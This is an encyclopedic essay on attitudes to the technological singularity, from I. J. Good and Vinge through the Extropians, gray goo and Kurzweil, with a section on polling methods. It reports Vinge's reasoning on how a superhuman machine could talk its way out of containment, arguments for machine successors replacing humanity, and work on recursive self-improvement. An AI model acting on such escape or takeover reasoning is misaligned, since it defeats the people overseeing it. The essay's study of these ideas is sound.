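# Public attitudes to the technological singularity, from fear and welcome to indifference

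## What the singularity is and how attitudes to it are measured

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. The name comes from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where a plotted equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results; theoretical models predict one at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism of the technological singularity in 1965, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named it in 1983. Some people dread the prospect, some hope for it and some do not much care. It is hard to measure how many people are in each group, partly because the terms are vague and partly because pollsters usually ask about something slightly different.

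Even specialists use the word in stronger and weaker senses. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable results, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word in an intermediate sense, to mean an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

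Two further terms describe how advanced a machine is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can do. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. Chalmers suggests it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A person can expect AGI within a few years and still think superintelligence is a fantasy, so we can learn only a little about people's views on one from a poll about the other.

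### The loop of self-improvement

The case for expecting a singularity rests on a feedback loop. Designing machines is mental work, so if engineers build a machine that is slightly better at it than they are, that machine can design a better one than they could have. The new machine can then design a still better one, and so on. If each generation also runs faster than the last, the time between generations shrinks. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of the argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are machines running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out a real infinity, but he thinks human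 brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

The argument assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers admits people might question. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that keeps capable designers from using their capacity, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Public attitudes therefore matter to the forecast, because people who decided that a singularity would be bad might stop the research that leads to it.

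AI developers use the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says "We are not there yet", but part of the process was automated by 2026. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. METR, an independent evaluator, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. Lorica (2026) summarises the outcome in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up.

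Those figures are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that there is a "self" in the process, and points out that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Still, the loop had become a topic for general news readers. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, told them that crossing the threshold would not be dangerous in itself, but that safety researchers fear crossing it with rogue AI agents present and nobody in control.

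### Ruin, unveiling and indifference

Chalmers writes that an intelligence explosion could cure all known diseases and end poverty, or it could end the human race. So two people can expect the same event and feel opposite things about it.

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”, or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it first referred to a revelation of God's will and now tends to refer to the belief that the world will end very soon. He pairs that belief with another, that a new earthly paradise is at hand. According to Merriam-Webster's *The Secret Histories of 'Catastrophe,' 'Debacle,' and More*, sixteenth-century English writers used "catastrophe" for the final event of a play. Because the play was usually a tragedy, the word came to mean any unhappy ending and, in time, "a terrible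 disaster". Everyday English has blurred the two words, and Merriam-Webster's *Apocalypse* gives both "a prophetic revelation" and "a great disaster" as meanings. An apocalypse differs from a catastrophe only in the older sense, in which it leads to something new and doesn't just leave wreckage.

The catastrophe view is that the singularity threatens human survival or freedom, and that people should prevent it or make it safe. People who hold this view often speak of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important.

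The apocalypse view is that the singularity will end the present world and begin a better one, so people should welcome it. Singularitarians, who expect the singularity and want to bring it about or shape it, often lean towards this view. So do some followers of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. A person can hold both views, believing that the singularity will be wonderful if engineers get it right and fatal if they get it wrong. A singularitarian who works on AI safety probably believes this.

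Other people are indifferent to the outcome. Some of them care little about the end of the human era because they care little about what happens to other people. This stance is occasionally called "gray apocalypse", a rare label whose origin takes some searching to find. It is easy to confuse with disbelief, or with never having thought about the subject, because a person who considers superintelligence a fantasy will sound just as relaxed as one who expects it to kill everybody and does not care.

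Indifference also differs from the successor view, the belief that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity. That belief rests on a value judgement, and someone who cares a great deal about the future can hold it, for instance because they think machine minds would live better lives than human ones. The person-affecting view in ethics, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we do, is not indifference either. Someone who holds it may see no loss in later generations never being born, yet object strongly to a machine killing anyone alive today.

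### What a pollster can ask

Pollsters get at these attitudes through four kinds of question, and the answers often point in different directions.

In a likelihood question, respondents forecast what will happen. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov, working for Yahoo, surveyed 1,770 US adults, and 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Android Central reported this figure in an article titled *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. If the headline is also accurate, more than a tenth of the respondents must have called both futures likely. Both could happen, since a machine could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but the overlap suggests that some respondents use "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "I can imagine it".

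Questions about worry measure how people feel. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and that their views on work, politics, the military and data centres reflected this concern. Someone can be very worried about AI in this sense without having thought about extinction.

In a severity question, respondents judge how bad an event would be if it happened. Even for extinction, where the answer may seem obvious, this question best separates the catastrophe view from the successor view and from indifference, because people with any of these attitudes can give the same odds.

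Policy questions are about what governments or companies should do. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, put such questions to Americans about machines that match or exceed top human experts. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a preference for strong, independent oversight. The group has a stake in that answer, and it encouraged independent researchers to run more such studies.

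The question a poll asks can change how the public's attitude to AI appears. Suppose a respondent, Dana, thinks it "somewhat likely" that AI will one day wipe out humanity, is "not very" worried about it, and wants governments to pause development of the most advanced AI. Now suppose everyone in a country shares her views, and three polling firms each ask about only one of them. All three could report accurate results and still give different impressions. The first would find that 100% think extinction somewhat likely, and might describe a public that expects catastrophe. The second would find that 0% are very worried, and might describe a calm public. The third would find that 100% support a pause, which suggests a public that wants firm action.

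Dana need not be confused, either. She may think the danger is eighty years off, or that there is no point in worrying about what she cannot influence, and she sees no downside for herself in a pause. But no polling firm has asked her how bad extinction would be. Someone who saw only her answer on worry could think she was indifferent. Her support for a pause is evidence against that, but it isn't conclusive, since she might want the pause to protect her job.

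Another aspect of attitudes is salience, or how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them about it. Dana's three answers don't show this, because each interviewer raised the subject. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) came a little closer by asking US adults what type of technology first comes to mind when they think about AI, although the question still included the words "artificial intelligence". Chatbots were the most common answer, and 8% named robots and science fiction.

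### Samples, margins and a missing word

Almost every figure about public opinion on AI comes from a sample. A survey is representative if pollsters have drawn or weighted its sample to match a whole population. To draw a sample, they select people at random, so that each person has a known chance of inclusion. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a panel selected this way, with 1,320 US adults in its June–July wave. Weighting adjusts for differences between the people who answered and the population. If people under 30 make up a fifth of all adults but only a tenth of the sample, the pollster counts each of them twice. Morning Consult (2023) weighted 2,203 online interviews by age, gender, race, education and region. A website poll open to anyone has neither safeguard, and a large number of responses doesn't make up for that.

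The margin of error is how far chance alone is likely to move a survey result from the true figure. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 samples in 100 will fall within it. With 2,203 people and an even split, the margin is 2.1 percentage points, consistent with the ±2 that Morning Consult reports. For Annenberg's 1,320 people it is 2.7 points before adjusting for weighting, which usually widens it. Smaller groups have larger margins, about 7 points for 200 respondents from one party. Comparisons over time are also less certain than single results, and a change of less than 4 points between two surveys of about 1,300 people each may be due to chance.

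The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It assumes random selection, so for a sample that depends mainly on weighting, it is only as good as the weights. It also does not account for respondents who do not understand the question, which is the main difficulty with the word "singularity". Many Americans do not know more common AI terms either. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% could identify "LLM" as "large language model", the technology behind chatbots. Among people who use AI every day, the share was only 41%.

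Unusually, Morning Consult's poll of April 2023 asked about "AI singularity" by name and explained the term in the question. It did the same for AGI, which it described as a machine's ability to "perform any tasks that a human is capable of". Taken literally, that definition includes physical work. About three in five respondents had seen, read or heard at least something about AGI, and two in five knew of the singularity. The company published the findings as *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, though some of that majority had presumably first learned of the idea from the questionnaire.

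Most pollsters avoid the problem by leaving out the word "singularity". As proxies, they ask whether AI will end humanity, escape human control or surpass human intelligence. Respondents can understand these questions without a definition, but two of the three describe outcomes that sound disastrous, so they suit the catastrophe view much better than its rivals. Someone who looks forward to machines replacing humanity can only answer that the outcome is likely and that she is not worried, so her answers are recorded the same way as Dana's.

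## 1965 to 2004: the first writers to hope for it or dread it

The fear that machines will take over is older than the idea of a singularity. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and he expected them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), published in the American business magazine *Fortune* that October, traced the fear back to Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. In 1965 a statistician gave a reason to want such machines urgently.

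### I. J. Good's wager

I. J. Good had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that once machines could design better machines, people would no longer need to work, and the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought which outcome occurred would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

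Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could match a human baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month after that. He also expected overpopulation, because disease would disappear, and unemployment, and he counted on the machines to suggest remedies for both. He wanted there to be only one machine, under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not fight. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. His guess for the date was 1978.

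*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the paper that made the idea famous, began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant what people now call a superintelligence, and he expected it to set off the loop of self-improvement, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is a little circular, because the machine would explain how to control it only if it were already willing to help.

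In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends, thinks Good saw such a machine as necessary for survival because he believed that the arms race, pollution and war had become too hard for people to solve unaided. If so, Good judged that people were in more danger without the machine than with it.

Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a biography. Writing about himself in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He wrote that international competition meant nobody could stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. No one read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat only found it after Good's death, when Good's former assistant gave him a copy. For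 years people had quoted the 1965 argument without knowing that Good had come to doubt it.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote that he would be surprised if this intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might arise in a single computer, or a large network might "wake up", people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

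Much of the essay is about whether people could avoid this or survive it. Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible at all, it would happen, even if every government was terrified of it. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would ensure that somebody else got it first. This argument would not hold if countries could agree on a ban and check on each other, a possibility he did not take seriously.

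Vinge was equally doubtful that a superhuman machine could be contained. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge did not expect built-in rules to work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

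Vinge wrote that human extinction was possible, but perhaps not the scariest outcome. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals. Minds roughly equal to ours might survive only as components of larger ones. Some might do nothing but process signals, while others might be human-like but so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital. In terms of existential risk, humanity would have lost its prospects even though something like people still existed.

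Yet Vinge also saw hope in the singularity. He described himself as a rampant technological optimist, imagined a universe full of benevolent gods, and admitted that he might wish to become one. He thought people could still influence how the singularity began, as a small disturbance can start an avalanche, though it might not be clear which way to push. Still, he would have been more comfortable thinking about it from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

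### The Extropians and everyone else

The Extropians were transhumanists who argued about the future on an email list. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get them to examine Vinge's idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the list held a discussion open to anyone from 6 to 20 September. Good was invited but did not comment.

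The thirteen were not typical even of people who had heard of the singularity. In his replies, Vinge noted that most critics he had met before doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that this was possible, and objected instead to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Their debate is therefore good evidence of what enthusiasts disagreed about, but we can learn very little from it about the public.

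Hanson doubted that self-improvement would speed up. He argued that designers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get smarter. Students likewise learn the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Halfway through the open discussion, he gave up on keeping it focused because he had decided that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than big changes after superhumans arrive. At about the same time, Vinge gave betting odds that ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was that there would be no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large systems.

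The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford predicted that "most of humanity won't take part". He reasoned that nothing works perfectly, so breakdowns and power failures would slow down any group that tried to break away. If a few people did get beyond view, most others would barely notice, though the few would still have to protect themselves from the envy of "outraged humanity". Michael Nielsen, another commentator, replied on the list on 7 September 1998 that he liked the implication that a singularity might be quick for one person and slow for a large group, but found the main claim questionable. He suggested that a superintelligence might get round the obstacles, and asked what would stop everyone else from following if the delay was only temporary. Vinge doubted that the new beings would depend for long on those who stayed behind.

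Some list members worried that they themselves would be left behind. In February 1998 a member who posted as den Otter warned that unless transhumanists got organised, only some of the rich and powerful would make it past the singularity. Another member, Paul Hughes, said he couldn't argue with that and asked whether anybody saw it differently. Randall (1998) disagreed with den Otter in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*.

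### Yudkowsky's case for hurrying

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the commentator who most wanted the singularity to come quickly. His argument resembled Good's from 1965, but with nanotechnology as the threat instead of the Cold War. He expected engineers to develop nanotechnology, here meaning machines built atom by atom, and thought it would soon kill everyone. It might do so through a war or through gray goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume all life on Earth. In *Major Technologies*, in January 1999, he named these as the most probable ways for humanity to die. He called a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, the best hope. He expected the outcome to be settled by 2025, whether good or bad.

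Three claims support the conclusion that people should hurry. The first is that the world cannot stay as it is. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, wrote that a singularity would eventually happen unless every human being died, that without one somebody would eventually blow up the planet, and that "there are no realistic stable states except those two." A simple calculation shows why someone might think so. If civilisation had a 3% chance of destroying itself every year, its chance of surviving 20 years would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, and of surviving a century, under 5%. Any constant risk, however small, leads to near-certain ruin over a long enough time. This reasoning fails if people can keep reducing the yearly risk, perhaps through treaties or better defences.

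The second claim is that nobody can stop the rival technology. In a late-1998 exchange with another list member, Billy Brown, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted "to beat the nanotechnologists". He argued that trying to slow them down would only mean that Saddam Hussein got the technology instead of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. In a March 1999 post quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999), he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 but a seed AI realistically only in 2020, and gave humanity at most a 30% chance.

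The third claim is that a superintelligence would be safer than the alternatives, or at least better. In his contribution to Hanson's debate, Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. He reasoned that smarter minds would be better at discovering what is truly good and at bringing it about. If they exterminated people, he argued, they would have reasons so compelling that their victims, given the same intelligence, would agree. He acknowledged that he might be "suicidally wrong" if there is no moral truth to discover and each creature just wants what it wants.

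Good had wanted to give the machines the aim of serving people. Yudkowsky thought it hideously dangerous to program an AI with any arbitrary goal, because the machine might reinterpret the words. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also commenting in 1998, disagreed with Yudkowsky about what a superintelligence would do by default. He argued that it would have no reason to replace its fundamental values with worthier ones. Its only goal could be to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing. This disagreement matters a great deal to the case for hurrying, because if intelligence does not bring goodness, a superintelligence built in a rush could itself kill everyone.

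Other members objected to different parts of the argument. Brown thought gray goo was implausible because even a fairly specialised molecular machine would have more components than a space shuttle, and because progress would come in small steps that left no group far ahead. Yudkowsky had written that he would trust an AI over any human, but Brown trusted no single being with unlimited power and preferred a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments and thought this was a reason to be careful. He observed that many successful ideologies have told people that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

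When Yudkowsky wrote that without transhuman intelligence "we're dead meat", den Otter replied, "Not necessarily. Not all of us anyway", and proposed a space vehicle to carry "us" out of harm's way. This is about as close as these posts come to indifference towards other people's fate, though wanting to escape does not prove a lack of concern for those left behind.

Yudkowsky later reversed his position and worked to prevent the disaster he had once discounted. He, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

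### Machines as children, and a war over building them

The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier offered a gentler version of Yudkowsky's willingness to put the singularity before humanity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. They would inherit our culture and knowledge but not our genes, and like grown children they would eventually go their own way while we, the ageing parents, faded out. He also thought some people could go with them. According to Mareš's summary of the book in *Technological Singularity* (2026), a machine would one day be able to simulate a human brain and its consciousness completely, so a person could move into a computer and remain the same person. Scholars of religion later compared this to the promise of eternal life.

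Moravec held an early form of the successor view, which some people still hold. It depends on the machines continuing something that we value. Calling them children makes that easy to assume, because parents usually want their children to outlive them. But the machines could instead be like strangers who take over the parents' home, depending on what goals they turn out to have. By 1998 Moravec also had a version in which people kept more. Vinge described it as a slow transition that leaves the Earth to old-style humans, while "hardball competition" rules everywhere else.

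The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a war rather than a peaceful handover. He forecast that during the twenty-first century people would split into two camps over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, short for "artificial intellects". Cosmists would want to build them because they would see this as humanity's highest purpose. Terrans would want to stop the Cosmists because they would think any risk of extinction too high. De Garis expected the war to kill billions, and he made it the subject of his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. His own sympathies were largely with the Cosmists. On his forecast, attitudes to the singularity could cause a catastrophe before anyone had built a superintelligence. But the forecast requires both sides to care enough to fight, and it leaves little room for people with no strong opinion.

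### Gray goo reaches the newspapers

Few people read the Extropians list. The first alarm of this kind to reach a wide public was about gray goo, which does not need to be intelligent. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He asked readers to imagine a microscopic machine floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself in a thousand seconds, with each copy then doing the same. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals had not run out long before. Drexler included that condition to show that such growth has limits, but readers are much more likely to remember the growth.

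He used "gray" to convey that such machines might outcompete every living thing and still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. They could be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable. The same objection applies to welcoming machine successors simply because they would win.

Drexler gave gray goo only two paragraphs and a note, but the magazine *Omni* brought it to a mass readership in November 1986. The idea badly frightened some people. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to Joy, one reader of Drexler's book recalled being seriously depressed for many months, convinced that gray goo would be worse than nuclear war.

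Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an unlikely opponent of new technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned readers of *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. He wanted scientists to give up some research altogether because he thought certain knowledge was too dangerous to pursue. Vinge and Yudkowsky had already argued that less scrupulous people would carry on if others stopped. Joy's proposal could work only if nearly everyone accepted it, which would require a level of public concern that the Extropians had never tried to create.

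His essay prompted the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas to publish the first quantitative analysis of gray goo later in 2000. In Britain, the future King Charles III asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to investigate the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology, and the press responded with a great deal of commentary on gray goo. Editors evidently thought the story would interest people, but we can't tell from the coverage how many readers were afraid or how long their fear lasted.

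The Royal Society reported on 29 July 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. Drexler had also been trying to calm fears. That year he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued in a journal article that manufacturers would not need machines that copy themselves, because a desktop factory with fixed parts and conveyor belts would be more efficient. "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'," Drexler said. He believed the fear had interfered with research that had nothing to do with self-replication. He did not think nanotechnology was harmless. A factory that cannot copy itself can still make weapons, and he considered arms control a far greater issue than runaway "nanobugs".

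## 2005 to 2013: a popular idea and the charge that it is a religion

Gray goo had given newspaper readers a reason to fear the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a more hopeful view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicting that people would merge with their machines, escape disease and ageing, and reach the singularity in 2045. The book brought the apocalypse view to readers far beyond the Extropians' email list. It also made that view easy to mock, because its promise of endless life after a great upheaval resembles the Bible's.

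### What Kurzweil promised

Vinge had expected the human era to end soon after machines became cleverer than people, whereas Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines. He describes the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life, and people combine their knowledge, skills and quirks with the power of computers. In *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, a Los Angeles Times reviewer picked out his promise of a "radical upgrading of our bodies' physical and mental systems".

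In the article *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil wrote that the change would begin with overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the fields that had frightened Joy. He thought that scientists were already learning to reprogram human biology, and that this would virtually eliminate disease and greatly lengthen life.

Kurzweil got his dates by extending past trends into the future. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, the number would multiply by about 100 million from 2005 to 2045. Kurzweil argued that trends like this had persisted through wars, plagues and depressions, so they would probably continue. That is some evidence that such events don't stop them, but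 it doesn't show that physical limits won't, or that 100 million times as many transistors would make a machine intelligent.

The book was a New York Times bestseller, according to a biography on Penguin Random House's web page for *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, an earlier Kurzweil book. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University on a NASA campus in California, with Google among the sponsors. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions courses costing as much as $25,000, a Kurzweil film and a documentary. The article objects to the argument that people should take the singularity seriously because successful people believe in it, since successful people also believe in resurrection and reincarnation. All this shows that many people encountered the idea, but those who bought the book didn't necessarily agree with it.

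The journalist Joel Garreau interviewed both Kurzweil and Joy for *Radical Evolution*, also published in 2005, which describes three possible futures. In Heaven, disease and inequalities of wealth disappear. In Hell, dangerous technology spreads irreversibly and leaves humanity close to extinction. In Prevail, people muddle through and keep enough control to shape what happens. Heaven and Hell correspond roughly to the apocalypse and catastrophe views. Prevail differs from both because technology alone does not determine the outcome.

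Garreau also imagined humanity dividing into three groups: the Enhanced, who use the new technology on themselves; the Naturals, who could use it but refuse; and the Rest, who cannot get it. It would make little difference to the Rest whether they welcomed the technology.

### Geraci's four steps

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between these hopes and older ones. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he examined popular science books on robotics and AI and found a pattern he knew from early Jewish and Christian writing. His main examples were Moravec and Kurzweil, who had popularised Moravec's ideas. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, set out the argument in four steps and named 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation among the religious models.

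The first step is a divided world. Ancient apocalyptic writers set good against evil, and 4 Ezra contrasts the present age with a better one to come. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, machine from biology and software from hardware, and they value the first of each pair more. The second step is alienation, the feeling of being trapped on the wrong side of that division. The Jews who wrote 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra were mourning the Romans' destruction of Jerusalem. The roboticists complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die.

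A new world then puts this right. It is the New Jerusalem in Revelation, and in Moravec's version it is the "Mind Fire", a civilisation of thinking machines that spreads across the universe. Kurzweil writes of the universe "waking up". Finally, people must change to live there. Paul promises in 1 Corinthians that the dead will rise in imperishable bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds into machines, a change they attribute to evolution rather than to God.

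Geraci also found that the two stories follow the same order. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the planet is finally destroyed. In the technological version, machines produce a paradise on Earth before biological life gives way.

The comparison fits Kurzweil very well but the catastrophe view badly. In a later book extract published by ThePrint, Geraci denies that disaster films are truly apocalyptic, since no better world follows. By that standard, expecting a superintelligence to kill everybody is not truly apocalyptic either. Geraci also chose books by popular science writers, who have every reason to be visionary, so the books are weak evidence of what most AI researchers believed. Ali objects that Geraci looked only at religion and so missed the part that race plays in these stories.

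### Hope and despair at close range

A few years after Geraci's study of books, the anthropologist Beth Singler observed two groups of people that she chose to represent hope and despair about AI. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she concluded that both stem from anxiety.

The hopeful group was a student philosophical society that held a two-day conference at an old British university in 2016. About 50 to 60 people came, and on the first day Singler counted four men for every woman. A speaker she calls E told the audience they had a strong ethical duty to eliminate unpleasant experiences, partly by altering people to be happier from birth. Listeners brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that drugs its lower classes into contentment. E replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, while truly happier people would be more active and go out and explore.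 Speakers treated the Earth as disposable. When Singler suggested that the society's search for an ultimate moral rule sounded like religious talk about God, members strongly denied it.

Her example of despair was LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would want people to have built it as early as possible, so it would have a reason to punish anyone who had known it was possible and not helped. If it could simulate the minds of people from the past, it could punish even those who had died. By this reasoning, reading the post put a person in danger, so the argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the monster that kills with a look.

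Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. Some members found the argument similar to one they had heard in Sunday school. Others compared it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because they stand to gain or lose so much if he exists.

Singler's cases show that these ideas affected how some people felt and what they thought they should do. The cases don't show how common either reaction was, and the number of distressed readers is unknown. Her claim about anxiety is also hard to test. She counts the conference as anxious because its hopes reflected unhappiness with the present world, but almost any hope for improvement, including the hope for a cancer cure, reflects the same unhappiness.

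The same people often felt both fear and excitement. A reporter for Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, met singularitarians around Yudkowsky's institute and found "intense anxiety mixed with excited anticipation". When one of them described an alarming new scenario, another would say they were now really beginning to worry.

### Hughes and the people left behind

James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), criticised singularitarians although he was a transhumanist himself. He compared their beliefs to millennialism, the expectation that a completely transformed and better age is about to begin. But in his 2008 essay *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he tried to separate sound assessments of risk from the biases that tend to come with millennial hopes and fears.

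*James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists the biases as utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. Optimists underestimate the danger, pessimists overestimate it, fatalists think nothing anyone does will matter, and messianic believers think only a chosen few can save everyone else. Hughes put Yudkowsky's institute in the last category because it hoped that a small group could build a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from hostile ones, a hope he called magical thinking.

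According to Hughes, few singularitarians were as cheerful as Kurzweil about what would happen to the average person. Most expected they and other well-connected technical people would be among the lucky ones who merged with superintelligence. Some were sure the new beings would treat everyone else with godlike compassion, and others were not. Den Otter had raised this worry on the Extropians list in 1998.

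Singularitarians reacted to the religious comparison in different ways. Kurzweil included a joke photograph of himself as an end-times street prophet in his book. The Mormon Transhumanist Association welcomed the comparison and published a list of parallels between the singularity and the Mormon Millennium. Hughes writes that most singularitarians rejected it angrily. He quotes a Wikipedia passage, presumably by one of them, that contrasts the singularity with the Rapture, the moment in evangelical Christianity when God takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. According to the passage, the singularity differs because its outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, and because it involves no revenge on unbelievers.

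Hughes also feared violence. In 2011 a loose alliance of anarchist groups claimed responsibility for shooting a nuclear-engineering executive in Italy and trying to bomb nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland. In their manifesto, they warned of gray goo and named Yudkowsky's institute among dozens of targets. Hughes was puzzled that singularitarians who expected a catastrophe did little more than give a few dollars to research on friendly AI. He suggested this was because they had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near one another. They may also have thought that violence was wrong or would not work, or have held their belief less firmly than they claimed.

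### A survey of the institute's own readers

In 2013 Hughes published figures on who supported singularitarianism. More than 400 people had answered a survey aimed at the institute's readers, so the results did not represent any wider population. IEET reported that 48% of respondents called themselves technoprogressives, roughly meaning people who wanted transhumanist technologies but also wanted public policy to make them safe and share their benefits. Of these, 91% were male and 91% were white.

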